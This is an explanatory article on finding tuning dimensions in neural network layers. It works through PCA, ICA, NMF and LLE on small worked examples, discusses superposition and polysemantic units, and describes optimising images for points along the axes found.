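# Tuning dimensions in neural networks: finding them with PCA, ICA, NMF and LLE, visualising them, and testing the labels people give them

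## Tuned units, activation space and tuning dimensions

A tuning dimension is an attribute of a stimulus, such as the angle of an edge or the contrast between two colours, that accounts for much of the variation in how a group of neurons responds. Neuroscientists use the idea to describe cells in the brain. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) applied it to artificial neural networks and proposed a way to find tuning dimensions automatically. They measure how part of a network responds to many images, reduce the measurements to a few axes, produce images for points along each axis, and ask a person to describe what changes from one image to the next. The method's value therefore depends on how reliable that person's judgement is.

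### Units, activation vectors and bases

An artificial neural network passes its input through a series of layers of units, or artificial neurons. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The output is the unit's activation. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, apply the same weights at every position in the image. In these networks, a unit means a channel, which has one set of weights and one activation per position.

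The activations of all the units in a layer, for one input or one position in an image, form an activation vector. If the layer has 512 units, the vector has 512 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space called the layer's activation space.

Two units are enough to see how it works. Suppose that units A and B receive a picture of a single edge, with a tilt t between 0 degrees (vertical) and 90 degrees (horizontal) and a contrast c between 0 and 1, and that they respond as follows:

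A = c × (8 − t/15)

B = c × (2 + t/15)

Unit A responds most to vertical edges, unit B to horizontal ones, and both respond less when the edge is faint. Six inputs give six points in a plane:

| Edge | Contrast | Unit A | Unit B | Sum axis | Difference axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 1 | 8 | 2 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Diagonal | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7.1 | 0 |
| Horizontal | 1 | 2 | 8 | 7.1 | −4.2 |
| Vertical | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
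| Diagonal | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Horizontal | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 3.5 | −2.1 |

The last two columns describe the same six points in a different basis. A basis is a set of directions that can be combined in exactly one way to give each point in the space. In the neuron basis, each direction is a single unit. The sum axis, (A + B)/√2, and the difference axis, (A − B)/√2, form another basis, the neuron basis rotated by 45 degrees. Rotating the axes leaves the points and the distances between them unchanged, but it can make the coordinates easier to read. For example, an activation of 4 in unit A may come from a faint vertical edge or a strong edge at 60 degrees, whereas the value on the sum axis depends only on contrast.

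### Tuning curves and preferred stimuli

The vocabulary of tuning comes from experiments on animals. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of the cat, and the cells did not respond to spots of light and dark. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, recounts that after several hours on one cell, they inserted a glass slide with a black dot into their instrument and the cell suddenly fired "like a machine gun". The edge of the slide, not the dot, had triggered the cell by casting a faint line on the retina at an angle to which that cell responded.

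To draw a tuning curve, an experimenter varies one attribute, holds the others fixed and plots the cell's response. The stimulus at the curve's peak is the cell's preferred stimulus. *Analytic Model for Feature Maps in the Primary Visual Cortex* reproduces a curve from an adult cat that peaks at 90 degrees, and reports that such curves are typically about 35 degrees wide at half their height. A bar about 17 degrees from the preferred angle therefore typically produces half the peak response.

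The response of a single tuned cell can match several stimuli. If this cell responds at half its maximum, the bar may be at about 73 degrees, at about 107, or at 90 but faint. A second cell with a different peak would resolve most of this ambiguity, which is one reason neuroscientists began to study groups of cells.

Tuning curves and preferred stimuli both apply easily to artificial units. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a study of units that respond where fine texture meets smooth surface, uses tuning curves from neuroscience. A researcher can find a unit's preferred stimulus without searching through photographs, by having a computer adjust an image step by step until the unit's activation is as high as possible.

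### What the definition joins together

Dey and colleagues define a tuning dimension as an attribute that "accounts for much of the activation variance of a group of neurons". Variance measures how widely the activations scatter around their average. Across the six edges in the table, tilt accounts for 64 per cent of the two units' total variance and contrast for 29 per cent. The other 7 per cent comes from the interaction between them, since a change of tilt moves the activations less when the edge is faint. By this definition, tilt is the main tuning dimension of the toy layer and contrast is the second.

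The definition makes a tuning dimension an attribute of stimuli. Dey and colleagues, however, treat every axis that the reduction returns as a tuning dimension, and they report their results as a list of words, such as "Gabor angle" or "green/red contrast". (A Gabor filter is a small striped pattern that responds to edges of one angle and one width.) An attribute is a property of the picture, an axis is a direction in activation space, and a label is a viewer's description. The method works only if the axis follows a single attribute and the label names that attribute, and neither is guaranteed.

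The toy layer's difference axis reflects both tilt and contrast. At full contrast, it runs from horizontal edges at one end to vertical edges at the other. But a strong edge tilted by 22.5 degrees, which gives activations of 6.5 and 3.5, has the same value on the axis (2.1) as a vertical edge at half contrast. The axis carries 71 per cent of the variance, of which tilt accounts for 64 percentage points and contrast for the other 7. Someone who knew only an edge's value on the axis would therefore misjudge its tilt when contrast was low.

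A label can be wrong even when a unit's activations closely follow one attribute. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier that won the 2014 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The unit responds to curves, including the rims of clocks, which appear in many of the photographs that activate it most strongly. A judge who saw only those photographs could not tell whether the right label was "curve" or the more obvious "clock". But plain computer-drawn arcs, with no clock in the picture, also push units of this kind up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation.

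### Why single units may be a poor place to look

Reduction methods are useful because a list of each unit's preferred stimuli can miss information that is spread across units. At least in the brain, much information is not held in single cells. In *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, Cowley, Smith and colleagues (2016) applied principal component analysis, one of the four reduction methods that Dey and colleagues later compared, to the responses of monkey neurons to moving stripes. Most of the recorded neurons contributed to each pattern it found, some with positive and some with negative weights, much as A and B both enter the difference axis. The evidence is stronger in the prefrontal cortex, which is further from the eye. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* how experimenters could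 tell from the population's activity which task an animal was doing, even after leaving out every neuron that was selective for the task.

Some artificial units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the standard example, a unit in an image network that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The preferred stimulus of such a unit can mislead, because an image that activates it as strongly as possible may show a cat but no car. Polysemantic units are more common in some networks than in others. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* collects the observations, which go back to a 2013 study by Szegedy and colleagues, who found single units in vision models no easier to interpret than random combinations of units.

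One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units, so one unit has to represent several. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a very small network that had to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When all the features were present most of the time, the trained network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features whose directions are not perpendicular interfere with one another, but this causes little error if they seldom occur together.

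Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give an example in which two units represent three colours. Red is the point (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2). The first unit's activation rises with red and falls with green and blue, while the second's rises with green and falls with blue. A dark red made of one third red alone has the same point, (1/3, 0), as a salmon made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue. If mixtures contain at most two colours, each has its own point. No basis of a two-dimensional space can give three colours an axis each. Where superposition is heavy, a method for finding tuning dimensions that returns no more axes than there are units must therefore leave some features mixed.

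It remains uncertain how much superposition occurs in large networks, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would carry over from their small ones. Polysemantic units do not prove that a network uses superposition. Units A and B each respond to both tilt and contrast, but there are no more attributes than units, and rotating the axes mostly separates the two attributes.

Single units can still be meaningful. In many layers the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, which Elhage and colleagues think encourages features to line up with units. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this alignment in twelve language models. For each unit in one model, they looked for the best-matching axis in another and measured the correlation on sentences not used for the matching. The correlation averaged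 0.27 when the axes were the second model's own units and 0.25 when they were randomly rotated. The gap is small, but it appeared in all twelve pairs, and they cite an earlier study that found the same advantage in vision networks. However, the correlation was well below what they got with the best rotation they could find.

### Two precursors found by hand

Before 2020, researchers had found tuning dimensions in InceptionV1 by hand, in two different ways. Cammarata and colleagues began with an attribute. In a layer called 3b, they had noticed ten units that respond to curves. Each responds to curves facing a particular way, and changes in colour, brightness or texture hardly affect it. They rotated the stimuli in small steps and plotted the ten responses together. Each unit's response forms a bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation, and as one unit's response fades the next unit's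 begins, so the ten together cover nearly the full circle. One attribute, orientation, explains most of what the ten units do. To avoid seeing only what he expected, Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly one of the units responded to them. When he later compared his groups with that unit's activations, the groups separated cleanly.

The curve detectors are the best-studied family of units in InceptionV1, but for some orientations, no unit responds only to curves of that orientation. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Several of these directions, each a combination of units, respond to curves at orientations that no single unit covers. A unit that responds to two very different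 orientations split mainly into one direction for each, plus a remnant that still responded to both.

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, started from the activations instead. They ran a million photographs through InceptionV1, kept the activation vector at one random position in each, and used an algorithm to lay the vectors out on a flat map with similar ones close together. They divided the map into cells, averaged the vectors in each cell and produced an image for each average. They could trace paths by eye on the map of a middle layer. The fruit changes in size and number along one path, and a single person becomes a crowd along another. A third path goes from water across a beach to rocky cliffs, and the plants vary in how blurred they are along a fourth.

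These paths are labelled but have no axes. Carter and colleagues warn that they drew the paths on the flat map afterwards, and that a path that looks smooth there may run quite differently through the original space. The labels are also open to doubt. Carter and colleagues suggest that blur might help the network judge an animal's size, since close-up photographs of insects tend to have blurred backgrounds. Someone who labels that path "blur" has described the pictures correctly but may have missed how the variation is useful to the network.

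### The four steps

Both discoveries required an experienced observer, and Cammarata and colleagues spent months on the curve units after expecting to need a week. Dey and colleagues wanted a procedure that would propose the axes automatically. They also saw no reason to limit themselves to a two-dimensional map, which discards much of the information, when a layer may well have more than three tuning dimensions.

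1. Collect. Run a large sample of images through the network up to the chosen layer and keep one activation vector from each. Dey and colleagues used a million ImageNet photographs, though they suspected that far fewer would do, and took the vector from a random position, because the centre of a photograph tends to hold particular kinds of things.
2. Reduce. Apply a method that replaces the many unit coordinates with a few new ones. They compared principal component analysis (PCA), independent component analysis (ICA), non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and locally linear embedding (LLE).
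3. Visualise. Pick evenly spaced points along each axis, between the lowest and highest values observed, convert them back into activation vectors, and optimise an image for each until the network's response to it resembles that vector.
4. Label. Look along the row of images and say which attribute changes.

Dey and colleagues tried the procedure on artificial filters whose tuning they had set themselves and on the first two layers of InceptionV1. The first three steps run without supervision. The fourth took a person about two minutes per axis, and they called it subjective because people notice a change more readily when they expect it. They printed their own interpretations in an appendix so others could check them against the images.

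## How PCA, ICA, NMF and LLE turn activations into axes

### The data matrix

All four methods start from a data matrix A, which has one row per input and one column per unit. A convolutional layer can supply far more rows than needed, because it produces an activation vector at every position in the image. The first layer of InceptionV1 has 64 units at each of 112 × 112 positions, so a million photographs would yield 12.5 billion vectors. Dey and colleagues kept one random position per photograph, partly to save memory. They excluded the outermost ring of positions, where the edge of the picture distorts the responses. With N photographs and c units, A is an N × c matrix.

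The calculation uses nothing else about the photographs, so the axes depend on the sample as well as on the network. A random position is more likely to fall on sky or grass than on an eye, because sky and grass cover more of most pictures. An attribute that seldom varies in ImageNet will account for little variance, even if the units follow it closely, and may never get its own axis.

Each method replaces the c columns of A with n new ones, one per axis. An input's entry in such a column is its score on that axis. PCA, ICA and NMF link scores to activations by the same kind of sum:

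a ≈ m + s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ

Here a is an activation vector, s₁ to sₙ are its scores, and d₁ to dₙ are the components, which are directions in activation space. For PCA and ICA, m is the average activation vector; for NMF it is zero. Many sets of directions can fit the same sum, because any two directions that are not parallel can serve as coordinates for a plane. Each method therefore adds a constraint that determines which axes it finds.

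A layer of two units is enough to compare them. Suppose that two hidden causes, or sources, drive the units. Source 1 has strength u₁ and drives only the first unit. Source 2 has strength u₂ and drives both units equally. The activations are

x₁ = u₁ + u₂

x₂ = u₂

Source 1 therefore pushes the activation vector along (1, 0), at 0 degrees, and source 2 pushes it along (1, 1), at 45 degrees. The two strengths are independent, and each follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. They are never negative, usually small and occasionally large, much like the amount of a visual feature in a random patch of a photograph. A good method would recover the two directions from x₁ and x₂ alone.

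### Principal component analysis

PCA looks for the directions along which the activations vary most. It works from the covariance matrix C, whose diagonal holds each unit's variance and whose other entries measure how far pairs of units rise and fall together:

C = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ − m)(aᵢ − m)ᵀ

Along a direction d of length 1, the scores have variance dᵀCd. The first principal component is the direction that makes this as large as possible. Each later one does the same among the directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The solutions satisfy

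Cd = λd

so they are the eigenvectors of C, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. The eigenvalue λ is the variance along d. In practice, a program subtracts the average from every row of A, computes C, finds its eigenvectors, sorts them by eigenvalue and keeps the first n. An input's score on component k is dₖᵀ(a − m). Asking for more components leaves the earlier ones unchanged, and no other n directions rebuild the activations with a smaller squared error.

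In the example, the first unit has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1:

C = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

The eigenvalues solve λ² − 3λ + 1 = 0, which gives 2.618 and 0.382. The first principal component is (0.851, 0.526), at 31.7 degrees, and it accounts for 87 per cent of the variance. The second is perpendicular to it, at 121.7 degrees. Neither component lies along a source direction, and no perpendicular pair could match two sources that are 45 degrees apart. A step along the first component raises both sources, with the second source rising 1.6 times as much as the first. A step along the second component raises one source and lowers the other. Images made along either axis would therefore show two attributes changing at once.

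PCA recovers the sources when they are uncorrelated, drive perpendicular directions and produce different amounts of variance. The six edges in the earlier table happen to meet these conditions, so PCA returns the difference axis first and the sum axis second. But a network's features need not be perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues found small networks that arranged five features as a pentagon, with neighbouring features 72 degrees apart.

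The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, since d and −d have the same variance. Ties are a worse problem. If source 2 drove only the second unit, C would be the identity matrix, every direction would have a variance of 1, and PCA could return any perpendicular pair, even though the single units would be the right answer. Near-ties are almost as bad. In a large sample whose scores on two components are independent, the typical error in the components' angle, in radians, is about

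√(λ₁λ₂/N) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

With a million inputs, this comes to about 6 degrees if the two variances differ by 1 per cent. If they differ by 0.1 per cent, the sample barely determines the axes. This affects later components most, because their variances tend to be close together. A label for the fifteenth principal component may therefore describe an axis that would point in a different direction if PCA were run on another million photographs.

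### Independent component analysis

ICA drops the demand for perpendicular directions and asks for independent scores instead. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce it with two people talking in a room that has two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices, and the task is to recover the voices without knowing the weights. For activations, the model is

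a − m = Ms

where s holds the scores of the hidden sources and the columns of the mixing matrix M are the components. The only assumption about the scores is that they are statistically independent and, with at most one exception, not Gaussian, meaning that they do not follow the bell curve.

Independence is stronger than the lack of correlation that PCA guarantees. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of a pair of numbers that is equally likely to be (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The two numbers are uncorrelated, but each reveals something about the other, because if one is not zero, the other must be. The formal goal of ICA is to minimise the mutual information I between the scores, a measure of dependence that is zero only when they are independent. For uncorrelated scores with variance 1, Hyvärinen and Oja show that

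I(s₁, …, sₙ) = constant − Σₖ J(sₖ)

where J, the negentropy, measures how far a score's distribution is from a Gaussian one. Minimising dependence therefore amounts to making the scores as non-Gaussian as possible. The central limit theorem explains why this works: a sum of independent quantities is usually closer to Gaussian than the quantities themselves, so a mixture of sources looks more Gaussian than a pure source.

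Negentropy is hard to compute exactly, so FastICA, the algorithm that Hyvärinen and Oja describe and Dey and colleagues used, approximates it. FastICA applies a simple function, such as log cosh, to each score and compares the average result with the function's average for a Gaussian.

1. Subtract the average and whiten the data: rescale them along their principal components so that every direction has variance 1. With E for the matrix of eigenvectors and D for the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, the whitened vector is z = E D^(−1/2) Eᵀ (a − m).
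2. Choose a random starting direction w, of length 1, for each component.
3. Replace each w with the average of z·tanh(wᵀz) minus w times the average of the slope of tanh at wᵀz.
4. Make the new directions perpendicular to one another and of length 1, so that no two settle on the same source.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the directions stop turning.

Whitening makes the source directions perpendicular, so ICA only has to estimate a rotation. For 16 components, this reduces the number of unknowns from 256 mixing-matrix entries to 120 rotation angles.

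In the example, whitening multiplies the centred activations by the matrix [[2, −1], [−1, 3]] divided by √5. The source directions move from 0 and 45 degrees to −26.6 and 63.4 degrees, exactly a right angle apart. PCA has no way to find them there, because the variance is now 1 in every direction. The shape of the distribution still differs, however. A convenient measure of shape is kurtosis, which for a score y with mean 0 and variance 1 is E[y⁴] − 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and 6 for an exponential source. Kurtosis adds up over independent sources, and multiplying a source by α multiplies its kurtosis by α⁴. Along a direction at angle θ from source 1 in the whitened plane, it is therefore

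6(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

The kurtosis is 6 at each source and 3 halfway between them. The two whitened principal components each have a kurtosis of 3.6. Rotating the pair by 31.7 degrees raises both to 6, which aligns them with the sources. Undoing the whitening then recovers (1, 0) and (1, 1).

The result also shows that an ICA component involves two directions, one for measuring the source and one for changing it. Changing source 1 affects only the first unit, but measuring it requires both units, because u₁ = x₁ − x₂. The two directions generally differ in ICA, whereas in PCA they are the same. Producing images for an ICA component requires the direction for changing it, which is a column of the mixing matrix.

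ICA cannot determine a source's scale, because doubling the scores and halving the direction leaves their product unchanged, so programs usually set each source's variance to 1. ICA also cannot determine sign or order, so "the first ICA component" is just the one the program listed first. Apart from scale, sign and order, the answer is unique if at most one source is Gaussian. Two Gaussian sources would form a round cloud after whitening, and every rotation of the axes would fit it equally well. Hyvärinen, in *Publications by topic*, calls ICA "completely identifiable", in contrast to classical factor analysis.

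That guarantee holds only for data that fit the model. On other data, Hyvärinen and Oja point out, the same algorithm returns the most non-Gaussian directions. Activations in early layers seem to meet the assumption of non-Gaussian components. Dey and colleagues found that most activations were zero or close to it, and Hyvärinen and Oja report strongly peaked, non-Gaussian components for patches of natural scenes. The assumption that the components are independent is more doubtful. In the table of edges, halving the contrast halves the range of the difference axis, so the score on the sum axis limits the score on the difference axis. Contrast also scales the responses of many units together in real photographs.

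ICA has done well on real recordings where experimenters knew the sources. Hyvärinen and Oja describe a test that measured the brain's magnetic field through 122 channels. The volunteer blinked, moved their eyes sideways and clenched their teeth, and a digital watch lay a metre from the sensors. ICA returned separate components for the blinks, the eye movements, the heartbeat and, after a filter had removed slow changes, the watch. It split the jaw clenching into two components, apparently because two sets of muscles were involved. However, these sources are physically separate, so their independence is much easier to believe than that of, say, a leaf's colour and texture.

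The software also limits which sources ICA can find. Dey and colleagues used the versions of all four methods in scikit-learn, a free Python library. According to its *FastICA* documentation, whitening first projects the data onto the leading n principal components. With 16 components, ICA therefore searches within the same 16-dimensional subspace that PCA keeps. The two methods rebuild the activations equally well and differ only in how they place the axes within that subspace. Whitening removes any source with too little variance before the search for independence begins. In the two-unit example, ICA with one component would return the first principal component, at 31.7 degrees, instead of either source.

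### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Both PCA and ICA allow negative numbers everywhere, so a component can cancel part of another. NMF forbids this. It approximates A by a product of two matrices with no negative entries, the scores A′ (N × n) and the components D (n × c):

minimise ‖A − A′D‖², subject to A′ ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0

The double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. NMF requires non-negative activations, which a layer produces if its nonlinear function replaces negative sums with zero. NMF also constrains the factors to be non-negative, which is a stronger assumption because it means features can only add to a unit's activation.

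Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed a simple way to solve the problem. Start with two matrices of positive numbers, then alternate two updates, multiplying and dividing entry by entry:

D ← D × (A′ᵀA) / (A′ᵀA′D)

A′ ← A′ × (ADᵀ) / (A′DDᵀ)

An entry grows where the current product falls short of the data and shrinks where it overshoots. Each update multiplies the entry by a nonnegative ratio, so it never turns negative. Lee and Seung proved that no update increases the error. They proved the same for a second version that replaces squared error with a generalised form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between distributions. Neither proof guarantees the best solution, so the starting values matter. scikit-learn's *NMF* documentation lists several ways to choose them. The default solver in scikit-learn uses coordinate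 descent instead of these ratios, but it also alternates between the two matrices.

NMF can only add components together, so they often look like parts of a whole. When applied to 2,429 photographs of faces, each 19 × 19 pixels, NMF with 49 components produces localised patterns that resemble mouths, noses and other features. PCA produces ghostly whole faces, which have to cancel one another to reconstruct any particular face. When applied to the word counts of encyclopedia articles, NMF puts the word "lead" into two components, one with "metal" and "copper" and the other with "person" and "rules". This suggests that NMF could help with polysemantic units, since a unit that responds to two features could likewise appear in two components. But faces photographed from the front suit the method well, and there is no reason to expect clean parts from objects that bend or are photographed from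 very different angles.

Because NMF can't subtract, it needs two components to represent an attribute with two opposite ends. In the table of edges, it can use (8, 2) for a vertical edge and (2, 8) for a horizontal one, then add half of each to get the diagonal edge, (5, 5). An edge's tilt is then represented by the relative weights of the two components instead of a position along a single axis.

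NMF also doesn't always have a unique solution. In the two-unit example, x₂ is never negative and never larger than x₁, so all the activation vectors lie in the wedge between 0 and 45 degrees. Any two components without negative entries fit the data perfectly if the wedge between them contains all the points. One of them must be (1, 0), because any direction below 0 degrees has a negative entry. The other can lie anywhere from 45 to 90 degrees. At 90 degrees, the components are just the two original units, and the scores are their activations. Ordinary NMF therefore finds source 1, but the direction it finds for source 2 depends on the starting values.

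Some variants of NMF address this by choosing the narrowest wedge that contains all the data. In the example, this recovers both sources because some inputs contain almost only source 1 and others almost only source 2. The ratio x₂/x₁ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so in a sample of a million inputs, the smallest and largest ratios are typically within about a millionth of the wedge's edges at 0 and 1.

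Ordinary NMF can also succeed under some conditions. If we add a third unit that responds only to source 1, the source directions become (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Each source now has a private unit, one that the other source does not drive, and each has inputs in which it is almost alone. These two conditions are enough to make an exact factorisation unique, apart from scale and order, when n equals the rank of A (the number of dimensions that the data span). Any other exact factorisation must have the form A′Q and Q⁻¹D for some invertible matrix Q. The inputs with a single active source force every entry of Q to be non-negative, and the private units do the same for Q⁻¹. A matrix and its inverse can both be non-negative only if the matrix just reorders and rescales. Weaker conditions can also be enough, but the private-unit condition fails if every unit in a layer is polysemantic (responds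 to several features), because then no feature has a private unit.

The number of components, n, matters more in NMF than in PCA. In the two-unit example, the best non-negative direction for n = 1 is at 28.2 degrees, but that direction need not appear when n = 2. NMF components also have no natural order, so a set of six is not simply an earlier set of three with three more added. NMF can return more components than there are units, as sparse autoencoders do, but without a further constraint the extra components make the solution even less definite.

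### Locally linear embedding

PCA, ICA and NMF each assign a component one direction that is the same everywhere in activation space. LLE instead assumes that the activation vectors lie near a smooth, possibly curved surface, and tries to flatten it. *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction by Locally Linear Embedding* (Roweis and Saul, 2000) describes the method in three steps.

1. Find the K nearest neighbours of each activation vector.
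2. Find the weights that best rebuild each vector from its neighbours. These minimise Σᵢ |aᵢ − Σⱼ Wᵢⱼaⱼ|², where the weights for each vector add up to 1 and only neighbours have a weight other than zero.
3. Keep the weights and give each input a new position y, with only n coordinates, so that the same weights rebuild it as well as possible. These positions minimise Σᵢ |yᵢ − Σⱼ Wᵢⱼyⱼ|².

If a vector lies on the straight line between two neighbours, a third of the way along, its weights are 2/3 for the nearer neighbour and 1/3 for the other. These weights stay the same if the whole neighbourhood moves, turns or changes size. Saul and Roweis (2003), in *Think Globally, Fit Locally*, compare LLE to cutting the surface into small patches with scissors and laying them out flat. The patches have to fit together because the neighbourhoods overlap.

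Step 3 alone could be solved by putting every input at the same point, so LLE also requires the coordinates to average zero, be uncorrelated and have variance 1. The solution comes from the eigenvectors of (I − W)ᵀ(I − W), where I is the identity matrix. The product has a row and a column for every input, but almost all of its entries are zero. LLE discards the eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, which gives every input the same value, and takes the coordinates from the n eigenvectors with the next smallest eigenvalues.

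Saul and Roweis tested LLE on data with two known attributes. They made images of 3,009 pixels by pasting one face at 961 positions over random noise, so only the face's horizontal and vertical position varied consistently. With four neighbours per image, LLE arranged the images by face position and placed those with the face in a corner at the corners of its map. PCA failed to keep neighbouring positions together. Roweis and Saul also applied LLE to 2,000 photographs of one person's face, and its first two coordinates were related to pose and expression.

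LLE needs enough data to make each neighbourhood nearly flat, and a suitable number of neighbours, K. Roweis and Saul note that LLE can be expected to recover fewer than K dimensions. Dey and colleagues tried two numbers of coordinates, and the larger, six, therefore requires at least seven neighbours. They do not report the K they used, and the default in scikit-learn's *LocallyLinearEmbedding* is five. Increasing K can also make the results worse, because a larger neighbourhood is less likely to be flat.

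LLE's objective determines the shape of the flattened surface but not its axes, because rotating all the positions together leaves the error in step 3 unchanged. The program still orders the axes by eigenvalue, which makes them unique apart from sign unless eigenvalues tie. This ranks the coordinates by how well they fit the neighbour weights, not by how much the activations vary. Every coordinate also has variance 1, so LLE does not indicate which axis accounts for most of the activation variance, which is the axis needed to meet the definition of a tuning dimension.

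In the two-unit example, the data already lie in a plane, so LLE has nothing to flatten. Three neighbours that are not in line can reconstruct any point in that plane exactly, so every linear coordinate fits perfectly. The whitened cloud is therefore a perfect solution at every rotation, and LLE cannot determine the rotation that ICA had to find.

### Getting back to activation space

To produce an image for a point on an axis, Dey and colleagues first had to convert the point into an activation vector. The sum at the start of this section does this for PCA, ICA and NMF. A point with score t on component k and zero on all the others becomes m + t·dₖ for PCA and ICA, and t·dₖ for NMF. All three methods have this conversion in scikit-learn, where it is called the inverse transform. For ICA, it applies the mixing matrix. The inverse transform doesn't restore what the reduction discarded, so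 an activation vector rebuilt from 16 components lies in the subspace of those components even if the original did not.

The rebuilt vector may also be one that the network cannot produce. In the two-unit example, the average activation is (2, 1), and inputs that leave both units nearly silent have the lowest score on the first principal component. Rebuilding a vector from that score alone gives about (0.11, −0.17), but the second unit's activation is never negative. Dey and colleagues' procedure would start its row of images at this point. The ICA axes avoid the problem here. With source 1 absent and source 2 at its average, the rebuilt vector is (1, 1), which the network can produce.

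In the example, the negative end of an ICA axis shows only that a source is missing, although Dey and colleagues write that the positive and negative ends of a PCA or ICA axis "represent opposite concepts", with the average activation vector in between. An NMF axis starts at zero and has no negative end. If the other scores are zero, points along the axis differ only in length, not direction, so an image optimiser that compares only directions will have the same target at every point.

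LLE has no matching formula. Each of its coordinates is a list of positions for the sampled inputs rather than a direction, and a step along it can correspond to different directions in different parts of activation space. Scikit-learn's LLE class can compute coordinates for new activation vectors, but it has no inverse transform. Dey and colleagues write that they applied an inverse transform to the sampled points, but they don't explain what they used for LLE.

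Saul and Roweis describe a way to convert a new point on the map into an activation vector. The method finds the point's nearest neighbours among the mapped inputs, computes the weights that best rebuild the point from them, and applies the same weights to the neighbours' original activation vectors. This requires keeping the whole sample, and the result can jump when the point's set of neighbours changes. A row of images made this way might change abruptly even where the network's responses do not. Points on an axis can also fall in an empty part of the map, where the nearest neighbours are far away and a weighted sum of their activation vectors may not resemble any real one. As an alternative, Saul and Roweis fit a probabilistic model made of many small linear pieces, which can predict activations from map positions, but this second model has its own errors.

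| Method | Constraint | Signs allowed | Ordering | Uniqueness | Way back to activation space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Perpendicular directions, uncorrelated scores | Positive and negative | By variance | Unique apart from sign, unless variances tie | Average plus scores times directions |
| ICA | Independent scores | Positive and negative | None | Unique apart from sign, scale and order, if the model holds and at most one source is Gaussian | Average plus mixing matrix times scores |
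| NMF | No negative scores or directions | Zero and positive only | None | Not unique in general; unique apart from scale and order if, for example, every source has a private unit and inputs of its own | Scores times directions |
| LLE | Same neighbour weights before and after | Positive and negative | By fit to the neighbour weights | Objective leaves rotation open; program picks axes by eigenvalue | No formula; interpolation between neighbours or a separate model |

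## How stimuli are produced for each point on an axis

The inverse transform turns a point on an axis into an activation vector, which is a list of numbers, but a judge needs a picture. In 2020 Dey and colleagues generated an image for each point by optimisation, and in later work the same group used patches of photographs instead. The two kinds of picture can suggest different labels for the same axis.

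### Choosing the points

The 2020 procedure takes 32 points on each axis, evenly spaced between the lowest and highest scores in the sample. Dey and colleagues also tried spacing the points by density, with an equal share of the sampled activations between each point and the next. Because most activations are zero or close to it, this crowded the points near zero, and the images varied less.

The two-unit example with hidden sources shows how strong the crowding can be. Each source has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the largest of a million values is typically about 14.4. If the 32 points divide the inputs into equal shares, 31 of them lie between 0 and 3.4, leaving one point for the upper three quarters of the range. With even spacing, 24 points lie above 3.4, but only about 3 per cent of inputs are that strong, so most of the row depicts rare inputs.

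A label based on such a row may therefore describe the extremes better than the ordinary cases. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that the highest range of a neuron's activations accounts for a very small percentage of its causal effect. Inputs that produce lower activations are often very different from the strongest examples, which do not reliably predict them. An evenly spaced row at least includes some intermediate values, unlike a display of only the strongest examples.

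### Optimising an image to match a direction

For each target vector a, Dey and colleagues look for the image I that maximises

(1/wh) Σᵢ Σⱼ (a · bᵢⱼ) / (‖a‖ ‖bᵢⱼ‖)

Here bᵢⱼ is the activation vector that the image produces at position (i, j), and w and h are the width and height of the layer's grid. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The program runs the current image through the network, calculates which small change to the image would raise the average similarity, makes that change and repeats.

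The formula sets the same target activation vector at every position, which is often impossible to match. For example, a unit that responds to dark-to-light changes from left to right cannot be equally active everywhere, because the brightness would have to keep rising across the whole picture. In such cases, the best image only approximates the target. Dey and colleagues also tried matching the target at a single position, but found the results harder to interpret.

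When the program adjusted each pixel separately, the images resembled noise. Dey and colleagues therefore represented each image as a sum of waves, using a Fourier basis, and scaled all the frequencies to have the same energy. A sum of waves can still represent any picture, including noise, but each adjustment now changes a pattern that extends across the whole image, which makes broad, smooth changes easier to make.

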